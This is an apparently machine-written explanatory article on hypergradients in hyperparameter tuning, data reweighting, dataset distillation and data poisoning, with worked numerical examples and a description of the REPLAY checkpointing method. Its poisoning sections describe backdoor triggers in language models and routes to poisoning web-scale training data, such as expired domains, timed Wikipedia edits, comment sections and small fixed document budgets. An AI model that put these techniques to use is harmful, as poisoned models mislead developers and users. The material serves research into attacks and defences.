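# Hypergradients in data poisoning, hyperparameter tuning, data reweighting and dataset distillation

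## Training as a function of its data and settings

A hypergradient is a derivative taken through the whole training process of a machine-learning model. It measures how some score of the finished model, such as its average error on new examples, would change if the training data or settings changed slightly. Engineers use hypergradients to tune settings, weight training examples, and compress a large dataset into a handful of artificial examples. Security researchers use them to find the changes to a dataset that would harm a model most. Some papers call hypergradients metagradients.

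### What happens in training

A model is a formula with adjustable numbers called parameters. *Hyperparameter Optimization in Machine Learning* (Franceschi, Donini and colleagues, 2024) uses a small model as its running example, a program that labels product reviews as positive or negative. In its simplest form, the program counts how often each word appears in a review, multiplies each count by that word's weight and adds up the results. If the total is above zero, it labels the review positive. The weights are the model's parameters. A large language model has billions of parameters.

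Training looks for parameter values that fit a set of examples. The training loss is a number that grows as the fit gets worse. For the review classifier it is the average, over all training reviews, of the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the correct label. The gradient of the loss is the list of its partial derivatives, one for each parameter. It points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so gradient descent steps the other way:

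$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\,\nabla L(\theta_t)$$

Here $\theta_t$ stands for all the parameters after $t$ steps, $L$ for the training loss, and $\eta$ for the learning rate, which sets the step size. On large datasets, each step uses only a small batch of examples.

Most large models train with a more elaborate rule. Adam, a very common one, keeps a running average of each parameter's past gradients and another of their squares, and uses both to set the next step. These averages and the parameters make up the optimizer state, which contains all the information from past steps that the next step uses. Adam's state holds about three numbers for every parameter, and retracing a training run requires recovering the whole state, not only the model.

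People have to choose some training settings, called hyperparameters, such as the learning rate, the number of steps, and the number of layers in a network. For the review classifier, they also have to choose whether to count short word sequences as well as single words. (Two reviews that differ only in where the word "not" appears have the same single-word counts, even if one describes a busy restaurant with bad food and the other a quiet one with good food.) Another typical hyperparameter is the regularization strength $\lambda$, which multiplies a penalty on large parameter values that the designer adds to the loss. A heavier penalty produces a simpler model, which fits the training examples less closely and may do better on new ones.

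Nobody can check that last point on the training examples, because the parameters have already adapted to them. Practitioners therefore hold some data out of training, called the validation set, and compare hyperparameters by the model's score on it. But someone who tries enough settings against one validation set will eventually find some that score well on it by luck. An unbiased final estimate therefore requires a third set that was not used to choose the parameters or the hyperparameters.

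### Two nested problems and one derivative

Training is a function that takes data and settings and returns a trained model. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent*, write it as $A(z)$, where $z$ contains the inputs one wants to vary, called the outer variables. These may be a learning rate, a weight for each training example, or the pixels of the training images. Everything else is fixed as part of $A$, including random choices such as the order of the examples. The same form covers hyperparameter research, which usually varies the settings on a fixed dataset, and data poisoning, which usually varies the data and keeps the settings fixed.

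A second function, $\varphi$, takes the trained model and returns a score, such as its loss on the validation set. The composite $F(z) = \varphi(A(z))$ maps the data and settings to the score. If every step of this computation is differentiable, so is $F$.

The inner problem is ordinary training: find parameters that fit the training data, with $z$ fixed. The outer problem is to choose $z$ so that the model trained on it scores well, or badly, on $\varphi$. An outer problem whose objective depends on the solution of an inner one is a bilevel optimization problem. In symbols, and with $\varphi$ now allowed to depend on $z$ directly as well,

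$$\min_{z}\ \varphi(z, A(z)) \quad \text{where} \quad A(z) \in \arg\min_{\theta} L(\theta, z)$$

and $\arg\min$ denotes the parameter values at which the training loss is smallest. Franceschi, Frasconi and colleagues (2018), in *Bilevel Programming for Hyperparameter Optimization and Meta-Learning*, used this form to unite hyperparameter tuning with meta-learning, in which a system trains on many small tasks so as to learn new ones quickly.

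The outer problem needs its own objective. The regularization penalty can only add to the training loss, so minimizing that loss jointly over parameters and hyperparameters would push $\lambda$ to its smallest allowed value, whatever the data, and the penalty would no longer restrain the parameters.

The formula also idealizes training. Real runs stop after a set number of steps, often well short of a minimum, and the loss of a neural network can have many minima, of which the run reaches one. *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) therefore warns that methods based on hypergradients need not solve the bilevel problem as stated. One can instead define $A(z)$ as the result of the run's last step. As Franceschi and colleagues point out in their 2018 paper, this definition lets $z$ include the learning rate, which affects where a finite run ends but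 is not part of the definition of an exact minimum.

The hypergradient is the gradient of the outer objective with respect to $z$, taken through training. *Natural Hypergradient Descent* (2026) gives the general formula, which in the present notation reads

$$\nabla F(z) = \nabla_z \varphi(z,\theta) + \left(\frac{\partial A(z)}{\partial z}\right)^{\!\top} \nabla_\theta \varphi(z,\theta), \qquad \theta = A(z)$$

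A change in $z$ can affect the score directly and by changing the trained parameters. The direct term is often zero. A validation loss, for example, depends on the regularization strength only through the model. The other term multiplies how much each parameter changes with $z$ by how much the score changes with that parameter. The matrix $\partial A/\partial z$ has a row for every parameter and a column for every outer variable, so it is far too large to write out for a modern network. Some methods avoid writing it out by going back through the steps of training, and others by using the conditions that hold at the end of training.

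The hypergradients of a model with one parameter can be computed by hand. Suppose that the training examples are numbers with average $a$, that the training loss is $(\theta - a)^2 + \lambda\theta^2$, and that the validation loss is $(\theta - b)^2$. Setting the derivative of the training loss to zero gives the trained parameter, $A = a/(1+\lambda)$. Let $a = 3$, $b = 2$ and $\lambda = 0$. Training then returns $\theta = 3$, and the validation loss is 1. The derivative of the validation loss with respect to $\theta$ is 2, and the derivative of $A$ with respect to $\lambda$ is $-3$. The hypergradient for $\lambda$ is their product, $-6$, so raising the penalty from 0 to 0.01 lowers the validation loss by about 0.06. Similarly, the derivative of $A$ with respect to $a$ is 1, so the hypergradient for the training average is $+2$. A model builder would therefore lower the average towards 2 to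 reduce the validation loss, while an attacker poisoning the data would raise the average to increase the loss.

Builders and attackers thus need the same derivative, so a better way to compute it for large models would in principle help both. How much it would help an attacker in practice depends on what data they can access and how much they know about the training run.

The calculation requires that $z$ can vary smoothly, as a learning rate or the brightness of a pixel can. Whether to include an example is a yes-or-no choice, so Engstrom and colleagues differentiate with respect to a continuous weight on the example, then convert the result back into a whole number of copies. Words in a document are also discrete, and this is harder to work around.

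### Data poisoning

Data poisoning is an attack in which someone inserts or modifies training examples to change the resulting model's behaviour. A taxonomy of attacks on machine learning by the US standards agency NIST (2025) dates the first known case to 2006. That attack targeted software that generated signatures for recognizing computer worms.

Indiscriminate poisoning lowers a model's overall accuracy. NIST calls it availability poisoning, because a model that errs often enough is effectively unavailable for use. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras et al., 2020) describes an early example in which an attacker sends spam stuffed with words from legitimate mail. After training on this spam, the filter gives legitimate mail a higher spam score. Targeted poisoning causes one chosen error or behaviour and leaves the rest of the model's behaviour normal. In one attack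 the paper cites, a speech recognition system misidentifies a particular digit when a particular person says it.

A backdoor is a targeted attack that makes a model do what the attacker trained it to do when its input contains a trigger, such as a small patch in the corner of an image or an odd phrase in a prompt. Without the trigger, the model behaves normally. With it, a language model might answer a harmful request that it would otherwise refuse. Some taxonomies, including NIST's, list backdoors separately from targeted poisoning because the attacker has to reach the model twice, first through its training data and then with the trigger when the model is in use. For a defender, the more important difference is that backdoors are harder to detect than indiscriminate poisoning. Indiscriminate poisoning shows up in routine accuracy tests if it works at all, but a model with a backdoor can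 pass them because the tests are unlikely to contain the trigger.

All of these attacks fit the bilevel form. The poisoned examples are the outer variables, the victim's training is the inner problem, and the attacker's aim determines $\varphi$. Attackers do not have to solve this bilevel problem, since the spam attack, for example, requires only a list of common words.

What an attacker can achieve depends on the poison budget, which is the share or number of training examples the attacker may alter or add. Engstrom and colleagues let the attacker change at most $\varepsilon n$ of the $n$ training examples. Researchers working on images often also limit how much the attacker may change each image, so that a person looking at it would notice nothing wrong.

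In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) argue for measuring an attacker's budget as a number of documents rather than a share of the training data. The choice matters greatly for large language models. Their largest model has 13 billion parameters and trains on 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). A budget of 0.1 per cent, the rate in some earlier work, would be 260 million tokens, or roughly 155,000 documents of the length they use. A budget of 250 such documents is about 0.00016 per cent. One person could plausibly write and place 250 documents, but an attacker who needs a fixed share has to place more documents for every larger model.

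### Foundation models and who can reach their data

A foundation model is a large model that a developer trains on very broad data and that many others then adapt to their own purposes. Training usually proceeds in stages. In pre-training, a language model adjusts its parameters to predict each next token in an enormous body of text, mostly from the web. Supervised fine-tuning continues on a much smaller and more carefully chosen set of example answers. In preference training, people compare the model's answers, a separate reward model learns to predict which answer they would prefer, and reinforcement learning adjusts the main model towards answers that the reward model scores highly. Companies that build on the finished model may fine-tune it again with their own data. Each stage is an inner problem that starts from the previous stage's final parameters, so poison added early affects the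 final model only if its effect lasts through all later training.

Pre-training data are the easiest training data for an outsider to tamper with. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) describe two ways to do this in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*. The first exploits image datasets that are distributed as lists of web addresses, some of whose domains expire. Anyone who buys an expired domain controls what later users of the list download from it. In 2023, about 60 US dollars would have bought control of 0.01 per cent of the images in either of two well-known datasets. The second exploits datasets built from periodic snapshots of sites that anyone can edit. Wikipedia's moderators undo most vandalism within minutes, but its articles are copied in a predictable order, so an attacker can edit an article just before it is copied and the edit will stay in the snapshot.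 The maintainers of six of the ten datasets in the study have since adopted checks that a downloaded file matches the original, which prevents the first attack on those datasets.

An attacker can reach more training data through public comment sections. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimated the chance that a comment left on a random web page would end up in a training set. They detected comment systems on 3.4 per cent of crawled pages. In simulations, 71.9 per cent of the comments they planted survived the extraction of plain text, and 5.5 per cent of those survived the filters for low-quality pages. Multiplying the three rates gives 0.13 per cent. This estimate is high in one respect, because it assumes that moderators never block the attacker's comments. Even so, 0.13 per cent of documents is about twice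 Wikipedia's share of a recent training corpus.

Site owners have the simplest access, because they can serve a crawler whatever they like. In January 2026, a campaign called Poison Fountain began asking them to serve crawlers a stream of faulty computer code that it supplied. Landymore (2026) notes in *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems* that it was unclear how many site owners would join, or how easily AI companies could filter out the code.

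The later stages draw on fewer people. Fine-tuning data often come from outside contractors. An attacker might infiltrate them, though Souly and colleagues point out that researchers have done much less work on how practical this would be. Preference data may come from a large pool of human raters, any of whom could submit dishonest comparisons.

Access to the data is different from access to $A$. Engstrom and colleagues give their attacker the victim's training set and learning algorithm, which an exact hypergradient requires. The commenter in Graf and colleagues' scenario has no access to the developer's training code, data or model weights, and can at most run publicly released filtering tools. To use a hypergradient, that commenter would have to compute it on a proxy model that they can train and differentiate themselves, and hope that the resulting poison has the same effect on the developer's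 model.

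## Four problems that share one derivative

Hyperparameter optimization, data reweighting, dataset distillation and data poisoning all have the form $F(z) = \varphi(A(z))$. They differ in what $z$ contains, what $\varphi$ measures, whether the optimizer follows the hypergradient down or up, and the constraints on $z$. A model with one parameter and two training examples is enough for a numerical example of all four.

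The model predicts a label $y$ from an input $x$ as $y = \theta x$. Its training examples, written as (input, label), are (1, 1) and (1, 3). Training minimizes the ridge regression loss, which is the squared error plus a penalty on the squared parameter:

$$L(\theta) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{i} w_i(\theta x_i - y_i)^2 + \tfrac{\lambda}{2}\theta^2$$

Each example has a weight $w_i$, which starts at 1, and the penalty $\lambda$ starts at 2. *Closed-Form Linear-Probe Dataset Distillation for Pre-trained Vision Models* (2026) uses the same loss without the weights, and with matrices where this example has single numbers. Setting the derivative to zero gives the trained parameter:

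$$A = \frac{w_1x_1y_1 + w_2x_2y_2}{w_1x_1^2 + w_2x_2^2 + \lambda} = \frac{1+3}{1+1+2} = 1$$

The validation example is (1, 2), with loss $\varphi = \tfrac{1}{2}(\theta-2)^2$. The model predicts 1 where the label is 2, so the loss is 0.5. Its derivative with respect to $\theta$ is $\theta - 2 = -1$, so raising $\theta$ slightly lowers the loss. Each hypergradient below is this $-1$ multiplied by the rate at which $A$ changes with the chosen input. The denominator, 4, is the curvature of the training loss. In a neural network, the curvature is a matrix with a row and a column for every parameter, and people usually approximate multiplication by its inverse.

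### The four objectives

**Hyperparameter optimization** changes the settings and leaves the data alone. Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2023), in *Hyperparameter Learning under Data Poisoning*, write it as

$$\min_{\lambda \in \Lambda}\ L_{\text{val}}(A(\lambda))$$

where $\Lambda$ is the set of allowed settings and $L_{\text{val}}$ is the loss on a small validation set that the builder trusts. In the example, $A$ changes with $\lambda$ at the rate $-4/4^2 = -0.25$, so the hypergradient is $+0.25$. Descent lowers the penalty. At $\lambda = 0$ the model reaches $\theta = 2$ and the validation loss is zero.

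With one setting, trying a few values would have worked just as well. But grid search needs a full training run for every combination of values, and the number of combinations multiplies with each added setting. Gradient descent avoids this, but Carnerero-Cano and colleagues acknowledge that it may stop at a local optimum.

**Data reweighting** has one outer variable per training example. Liao, Dangel and Yu (2026), in *Efficient Bilevel Optimization with KFAC-Based Hypergradients*, give the objective as

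$$\min_{w \in [0,1]^n} L_{\text{val}}(A(w)), \qquad A(w) \in \arg\min_\theta \sum_{i=1}^n w_i\,\ell_i(\theta) + \alpha\|\theta\|^2$$

where $\ell_i$ is the loss on example $i$ and $\alpha$ is a fixed penalty. *BLADE* (2026) poses nearly the same problem for choosing the training data of language models.

The rate at which $A$ changes with the second example's weight is that example's error divided by the curvature, $(3-1)/4 = 0.5$, so the hypergradient is $-0.5$. Refitting the model with a weight of 1.1 confirms this, giving $\theta = 4.3/4.1 \approx 1.049$ and a loss of about 0.452, against the 0.45 that the hypergradient predicts. The first example has a hypergradient of zero because the model fits it exactly, so changing its weight does not change $\theta$.

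The limits on the weights matter as much as the derivative here. A weight of 5 on the second example would bring the validation loss to zero. If both weights must stay between 0 and 1, the loss can't fall below 0.5, because the useful weight is already at its maximum. That range suits someone who wants to discard bad examples, but it rules out emphasizing good ones.

Selection restricts the weights further, to whole numbers. In *Relax and penalize*, Venturini, Patracone and colleagues (2023) allow only 0 and 1 and require the weights to add up to a fixed budget. Their experiments show that the usual method, rounding fractional weights at the end, can work very badly. In one task, predicting how many comments a blog post would receive, the budget was 5,240 training posts, a tenth of those available. Rounding each weight to the nearer of 0 and 1 kept only about 515 posts on average and raised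 the validation loss from 297 to 2,891. Keeping the posts with the 5,240 largest weights gave a loss of 373, and using a penalty that gradually forced the weights to 0 or 1 during the optimization gave 327. So a correct hypergradient for the fractional problem can still lead to a poor selection.

**Dataset distillation** makes the whole training set the outer variable. Wang, Torralba and colleagues (2018), in *Dataset Distillation*, look for a synthetic set $S$ of $M$ examples, far fewer than the original set $D$ contains, such that a model trained on $S$ has a low loss on $D$:

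$$\min_{S:\,|S| = M}\ L_D(A(S))$$

Dataset distillation is a bilevel problem because every change to the synthetic examples requires retraining the model on them, as *Generalized Kernel Inducing Points by Duality Gap for Dataset Distillation* (2025) points out.

Suppose the distiller may keep a single example with input 1 and label $y$. The trained parameter is $y/3$. The squared error on the two original examples is smallest at $\theta = 2$, which is also the best value for the validation example, so the distilled example is (1, 6). Its label is twice as large as any real one because a single example has to offset the whole penalty. Other examples, such as (2, 6), give the same model. *Flexible Dataset Distillation* (2020) likewise fixes the inputs and learns only the labels, using the same ridge formula.

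The best single real example to keep is (1, 3), which gives $\theta = 1$ and leaves the validation loss at 0.5. Wang and colleagues see the same effect in images, where methods that select real examples need many more per category, partly because a distilled image does not have to be realistic. Their objective rewards a low loss on the original data, not similarity to the model those data would produce. Here the original data produce $\theta = 1$, and the distilled example does better by cancelling a badly chosen penalty.

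**Data poisoning** usually reverses the direction. Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2026), in *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings*, consider an attacker who adds a set $P$ of examples to the training data $D$:

$$\max_{P \in \Phi,\ |P| \le m}\ \varphi(A(D \cup P))$$

Here $\Phi$ is the set of examples the attacker could plausibly submit, and $m$ is the poison budget. For an indiscriminate attack, $\varphi$ is the loss on data representing the model's normal use, and for a targeted attack, it is the loss on a few chosen examples. In the worked example, the attacker replaces a training example instead of adding one, as in the attack of Engstrom and colleagues.

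*Manipulating Machine Learning* (Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues, 2018) was the first systematic study of such attacks on linear regression, where an attacker can move a label by any amount instead of switching it to another category. In the example, $A$ changes with the second label at the rate $1/4$, so the hypergradient is $-0.25$ and ascent lowers the label. If labels must lie between 0 and 3, the attacker stops at 0, which gives $\theta = 0.25$ and a loss of about 1.53. Extrapolating from the hypergradient alone would give a loss of 1.25, because the hypergradient is exact only for very small changes.

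Ascent would have a more serious weakness if the range were wider. If labels up to 20 were allowed, a label of 20 would raise the loss to about 5.28, but ascent from 3 would still go down to 0 and stop there. The result therefore depends on the starting point. *Defending Regression Learners Against Poisoning Attacks* (2020) tests its defence against attacks that begin with "boundary flipping". Labels are scaled between 0 and 1, and each poisoned label starts at whichever end of that range is farther from its original value.

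### Who controls what

| Problem | Who runs the final training | Data the optimizer can change | Limits | Measure of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperparameter optimization | The tuner | None | Range of each setting | Low loss on new data |
| Data reweighting | The model builder | The weight of every example | Range of the weights, or a number of examples to keep | Low loss on new data |
| Dataset distillation | The distiller, or whoever receives the distilled set | All of it | Number of synthetic examples | Accuracy near that of the full data |
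| Data poisoning | The victim | Usually a small share | Poison budget, valid values, risk of detection | Damage done before anyone notices |

A tuner differentiates the training run that will produce the final model, while an attacker usually has to guess at that run. In their 2023 paper, Carnerero-Cano and colleagues give the attacker full knowledge of the training data, the model, the loss function and any defence. They call these assumptions unrealistic in most cases but make them to measure the worst case. In their 2026 work, the attacker knows the data and the model but not the defence, which is closer to practice but still generous to the attacker.

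An attacker who knows everything about one training run still doesn't know enough if the victim reacts to the poison. The attacker in the worked example assumed a penalty of 2. A victim who retunes the penalty after the attack, using a trusted validation example, will set it to 0, which gives $\theta = 0.5$ and cuts the loss from 1.53 to about 1.13. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues therefore model both sides in one problem, where the attacker maximizes over poisoned examples while the defender minimizes over hyperparameters. They found that studies with fixed hyperparameters had overstated how fragile learning algorithms are. In their experiments on image classifiers, the tuned penalty rose as the attacker added more poison. It falls in the worked example only because this poison pulls $\theta$ towards zero, as the penalty does.

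Distillers are somewhere in between. They can prescribe how to train on their data, and Wang and colleagues optimize the learning rate together with the images. But their results depend heavily on what they know about the network's initial parameters. When these were known, a network trained on ten synthetic images of handwritten digits reached 94 per cent accuracy, compared with 99 per cent for the full 60,000 images. When they were random and unknown, a network trained on a hundred synthetic images reached only about 80 per cent.

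A calculation in the same paper explains part of the drop. For a linear model that takes a single gradient step from an arbitrary starting point, the distilled set needs at least as many examples as the input has features, because the step has to cancel the starting parameters in every direction. The worked example does not have this difficulty, because an exact ridge solution does not depend on where training starts. A simple task can still need very little data. *Dataset Distillation Efficiently Encodes Low-Dimensional Representations from Gradient-Based Learning of Non-Linear Tasks* (2026) tested a network on inputs with ten features, where the label depended on only one direction in the feature space. One synthetic example was enough for the first of its two distilled sets, but random training examples could not replace the distilled data.

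The share of the data under the optimizer's control also differs greatly. A distiller replaces all of it, while a poisoner has to outweigh the clean data that remains. Changing one of two labels, as above, poisons 50 per cent of the data, far more than most attackers could hope to control. If the attacker could only add the example (1, 0) to the two clean ones, $\theta$ would be 0.8 and the loss would be 0.72, less than half the loss from changing a label.

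Attackers also have to consider how their data look, because a victim who notices poison may throw away the whole training set. Distilled images often resemble random noise, which does no harm because the distiller isn't trying to deceive anyone. In their 2026 paper, Carnerero-Cano and colleagues therefore give the attacker a second objective, a low risk of detection, and let the attacker decide how much damage to give up for it. They argue that attackers often do better by altering more examples by smaller amounts. Their main case is industrial sensor data, where many devices come from the same few suppliers and share the same weaknesses, so compromising more of them takes little extra effort. That reasoning applies to other data only where poisoning more examples is similarly easy.

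### Cases that test the definitions

Poisoning can also be done by descent on $\varphi$. Wang and colleagues also distilled images that make a well-trained classifier mistake one chosen category for another after a single gradient step, while still classifying the rest correctly. They relabelled the chosen category in the original data and then minimized the ordinary loss on the relabelled data. This is distillation with a different $\varphi$, used for targeted poisoning. It is an attack because of the behaviour that $\varphi$ rewards, regardless of whether $\varphi$ is minimized or maximized.

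A poison budget does not describe this attack well, because the malicious images make up the entire batch for one training step and need not stay in any stored dataset. Wang and colleagues optimized the images over 2,000 trained classifiers and tested them on others, so the attacker does not need the victim's exact parameters. But all of those classifiers had learned from the same dataset, so the attacker still has to know a good deal about the victim.

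Cleaning flipped labels resembles poisoning in reverse. In the standard benchmark, data hyper-cleaning, researchers corrupt many of the training labels and then learn a weight for each example to minimize the loss on clean validation data. *Understanding the Generalization of Bilevel Programming in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2026) uses 8,000 training images and gives each a wrong label with probability one half. It reports the model's accuracy and an F1 score for the cleaner, which combines the share of flagged examples that are mislabeled with the share of mislabeled examples that are flagged.

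The worked example shows that the reversal is not exact. After the attacker has set the second label to 0, the hypergradient for that example's weight is about $+0.11$. Descent lowers the weight to zero, which leaves $\theta = 1/3$ and a loss of about 1.39. The loss before the attack was 0.5, so the cleaner has undone only about 14 per cent of the damage, because removing the false label does not restore the true one. An exact reversal requires the cleaner to have the same outer variable as the attacker. Descent on the label, with the same limits of 0 and 3, would raise it from 0 back to 3.

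Losing one example matters much less in a large dataset, so the difference between removing a mislabeled example and restoring its label is smaller there. The benchmark's errors are also random, whereas an attacker would choose the flips that do the most harm. A method that cleans random errors well has not been tested on those.

Unlearnable examples, which are data altered by their owner to prevent unauthorized training, are a harder case. A photographer, for example, might slightly change pictures before publishing them so that a model trained on them performs badly on normal pictures. In the version that Liao and colleagues test, a second network adds a small perturbation to every training image, changing each pixel by at most 25 of its 255 brightness levels. The outer objective is to maximize the trained classifier's loss on clean images.

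In the worked example, the owner can move each input by at most 0.1 but cannot change the labels. The hypergradients are $+0.25$ for the first input and $-0.25$ for the second, so the owner raises the first to 1.1 and lowers the second to 0.9. The model becomes $\theta \approx 0.945$ and the loss rises from 0.5 to about 0.556.

By the definition above, this is indiscriminate poisoning with a budget of 100 per cent. Engstrom and colleagues also call it poisoning when they list possible uses of their method. A protective measure differs from an attack in who has a right to the data, which the formula leaves out. Like other poisoners, owners do not know who will train on the data or how, but they can alter every example, which lets them keep each change small. They lose this advantage when a developer mixes their pictures with clean data from other sources, because the altered images are then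 only a share of the training set.

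## Differentiating through the training run

Training is a long sequence of small steps, each of which a computer can differentiate. Unrolling applies the chain rule to the whole sequence. It gives the exact hypergradient for the actual run, whether or not that run reached a minimum, so it also gives hypergradients for settings such as the learning rate.

### Working backward and working forward

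Let $s_t$ be the optimizer state after $t$ steps, and let $h_t$ be the rule for the next step:

$$s_{t+1} = h_t(s_t, z), \qquad t = 0, \dots, T-1$$

In plain gradient descent the state is just the parameters $\theta_t$. With Adam it also includes the two running averages. The outer variables $z$ can enter at every step, and whatever they change at one step carries through all the later ones. To add up these effects, let $q_t$ be the derivative of the final score with respect to $s_t$, written as a row of numbers. If the score depends on $z$ only through the model, then

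$$q_T = \frac{\partial \varphi}{\partial s_T}, \qquad q_t = q_{t+1}\frac{\partial h_t}{\partial s_t}, \qquad \nabla F(z) = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} q_{t+1}\frac{\partial h_t}{\partial z}$$

The calculation starts from the finished model and works back to the first step. At each step it adds the direct effect of $z$ on that step, then multiplies by the matrix $\partial h_t/\partial s_t$ to move one state earlier. Automatic differentiation, the software that computes gradients in ordinary training, can multiply a row of numbers by these enormous matrices without writing them out. Computing the hypergradient therefore takes a small multiple of the training run's computation, whether $z$ contains one number or millions.

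In the ridge example, which has training labels 1 and 3 and a penalty of 2, the gradient of the training loss is $4\theta - 4$. With a step size of 0.1, and with $y$ standing for the second label, each step is

$$\theta_{t+1} = 0.6\,\theta_t + 0.1\,(1 + y)$$

Every step adds 0.1 to the derivative of $\theta$ with respect to $y$, and every later step multiplies that contribution by 0.6. Over five steps from $\theta = 0$, the contributions, from the last step back to the first, are 0.1, 0.06, 0.036, 0.0216 and 0.01296, which add up to 0.231. The model has reached $\theta = 0.922$, so the derivative of the validation loss with respect to $\theta$ is $0.922 - 2 = -1.078$, and the hypergradient for the label is $-0.248$. For the fully trained model, the hypergradient is $-0.25$. The two values are this close partly by luck, because the derivative of $\theta$ is still 8 per cent short of its final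 value, but the unfinished model's larger error offsets most of that shortfall.

Franceschi, Donini and colleagues (2017), in *Forward and Reverse Gradient-Based Hyperparameter Optimization*, derived this recursion for any optimizer with smooth steps and compared it with a second one that runs in the opposite direction. Forward mode keeps a matrix $Z_t$ of the derivatives of the current state with respect to $z$ and updates it alongside training:

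$$Z_{t+1} = \frac{\partial h_t}{\partial s_t} Z_t + \frac{\partial h_t}{\partial z}$$

At the end, multiplying $\partial\varphi/\partial s_T$ by $Z_T$ gives the same hypergradient. Forward mode does not need any past states, and it produces a hypergradient after every step, so a tuner can adjust the settings during training. But $Z_t$ has one column per outer variable, and updating each column takes about as much compute as a training step. This is practical for a learning rate and a momentum setting. But Engstrom and colleagues, in one experiment, use the pixels of 1,000 small colour images as outer variables, which would require 3,072,000 columns. Reweighting, distillation and poisoning usually have many outer variables, so exact methods for them nearly always work backward.

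### What a few steps miss

Differentiating through only part of the run is an easy way to save time and memory. The ridge example shows how the derivatives of $\theta$ develop as the run gets longer:

| Steps from $\theta = 0$ | $\theta$ | Derivative with respect to the second label | Derivative with respect to the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.16 | −0.04 |
| 5 | 0.922 | 0.231 | −0.166 |
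| 10 | 0.994 | 0.248 | −0.238 |
| Limit | 1 | 0.25 | −0.25 |

After one step the penalty appears to have no effect, because its gradient with respect to $\theta$ is proportional to $\theta$, which started at zero. Someone tuning the penalty with one-step hypergradients would leave it at 2, although the best value is 0.

A short horizon can also reverse the sign of the hypergradient. Suppose the validation label were 0.5 instead of 2. After one step, $\theta$ is 0.4, which is too low, so the hypergradient for the second label is $-0.1 \times 0.1 = -0.01$ and descent would raise that label. But the finished model has $\theta = 1$, which is too high, so the correct hypergradient is $0.5 \times 0.25 = +0.125$ and descent should lower the label. This error is called short-horizon bias. The optimizer improves the model reached after a few steps at the expense of the model that full training would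 produce.

Truncation is a milder version, in which training runs to the end but the backward recursion covers only the last $K$ steps. In the ridge example, this captures a share $1 - 0.6^K$ of the full derivative, or 40 per cent for one step and 92 per cent for five. The factor 0.6 is $1 - 0.1 \times 4$, where 0.1 is the step size and 4 is the curvature of the loss. If the curvature were 0.04, the factor would be 0.996, and the last five steps would capture only 2 per cent. A neural network's loss curves steeply in some directions and hardly at all in others, so truncation changes the hypergradient's direction as well as its length.

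Recent experiments on language models are consistent with this. In *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026) learned weights for the training examples of reward models. They cut each training run into segments, differentiated through one segment at a time, and updated the example weights after each, so a run with 20 segments yields 20 updates instead of one. But segments only a few steps long significantly harmed the results, which they suggest may partly explain why some earlier attempts at learning weights failed. *Synthetic Data for any Differentiable Target* (2026) reports a consistent result from an experiment that used hypergradients to train a text generator, so that further training GPT-2 on the generated text would shrink one of the model's weight matrices. When the hypergradients covered a single training step, progress stopped early.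 The only version to make reasonable progress differentiated through a training run that used Adam.

### Recovering the states in reverse order

The backward recursion needs the optimizer states from last to first, but training produces them from first to last and normally overwrites each one with the next. Applying automatic differentiation to the whole run at once would require storing the intermediate results of every operation, which Engstrom and colleagues estimate would take terabytes even for a toy classifier of handwritten digits. Saving only the states, and recomputing the operations within each step when the recursion reaches it, takes far less memory but still too much for a large model.

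Maclaurin, Duvenaud and Adams (2015), in *Gradient-based Hyperparameter Optimization through Reversible Learning*, avoided saving the states by running training backward. Their method uses gradient descent with momentum, which moves the parameters by a velocity $v$ that averages past gradients. In slightly simplified notation, a step is

$$v_{t+1} = \gamma v_t - (1-\gamma)\nabla L(\theta_t), \qquad \theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + \eta v_{t+1}$$

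where $\gamma$ is a number below 1, such as 0.9. Given $\theta_{t+1}$ and $v_{t+1}$, subtracting $\eta v_{t+1}$ recovers $\theta_t$. One can then compute the gradient at $\theta_t$ and solve the first equation for $v_t$. Plain gradient descent has no such shortcut, because the gradient that produced the step depends on the parameters one is trying to recover.

This fails badly on a real computer because each step backward divides by $\gamma$, which enlarges any rounding error. At $\gamma = 0.9$, an error grows about 38,000-fold in 100 steps. Maclaurin and colleagues attribute the difficulty to optimization, which has to discard information to bring different starting points to the same minimum. In the ridge example, two runs that start at 0 and 10 differ by less than $10^{-10}$ after 50 steps, too small a difference for 32-bit numbers near 1 to represent.

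They solve this by saving exactly the information that each multiplication by $\gamma$ discards. They store parameters and velocities as integers, write $\gamma$ as a fraction, and save the remainder of each division in a buffer. The backward run uses these remainders to retrace the forward run exactly. At $\gamma = 0.9$, a step loses only about 0.15 bits per number, so the buffer needs about 1/200 of the memory that 32-bit copies would take. However, large models do not train in this kind of integer arithmetic, and Engstrom and colleagues chose a method that works with any optimizer.

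That method is a form of checkpointing, which saves some of the states and recomputes the others when needed. Saving every second state, for example, halves the storage and adds half a training run of computation. Maclaurin and colleagues judged that checkpointing would need too much memory for large networks trained over thousands of steps. REPLAY, the algorithm of Engstrom and colleagues, makes checkpointing practical by doing it at several levels.

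For a run of 4,096 steps with branching number $k = 16$, the first level saves 16 states, 256 steps apart. To work backward through the last 256 steps, REPLAY restarts training from the last saved state and saves 16 states, 16 steps apart. It then restarts from the last of those and saves 16 consecutive states. After the recursion passes back through these 16, REPLAY deletes them and moves on to the 16 before them. The saved states form a tree with three levels, so at most $3 \times 16 = 48$ exist at any time. Over the whole calculation, each level retraces the run once, which makes four passes including the original training.

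REPLAY stores about $k\log_k T$ states and runs training $1 + \log_k T$ times. It requires repeated steps to produce exactly the same states, so the data order and every other random choice must stay fixed.

For a model with 7 billion parameters, an Adam state holds 21 billion numbers. At four bytes each, that is 84 GB. The choice of $k$ then trades storage against time:

| Method, for 4,096 steps | States stored | Storage | Passes through training |
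|---|---|---|---|
| REPLAY, $k = 2$ | 24 | 2 TB | 13 |
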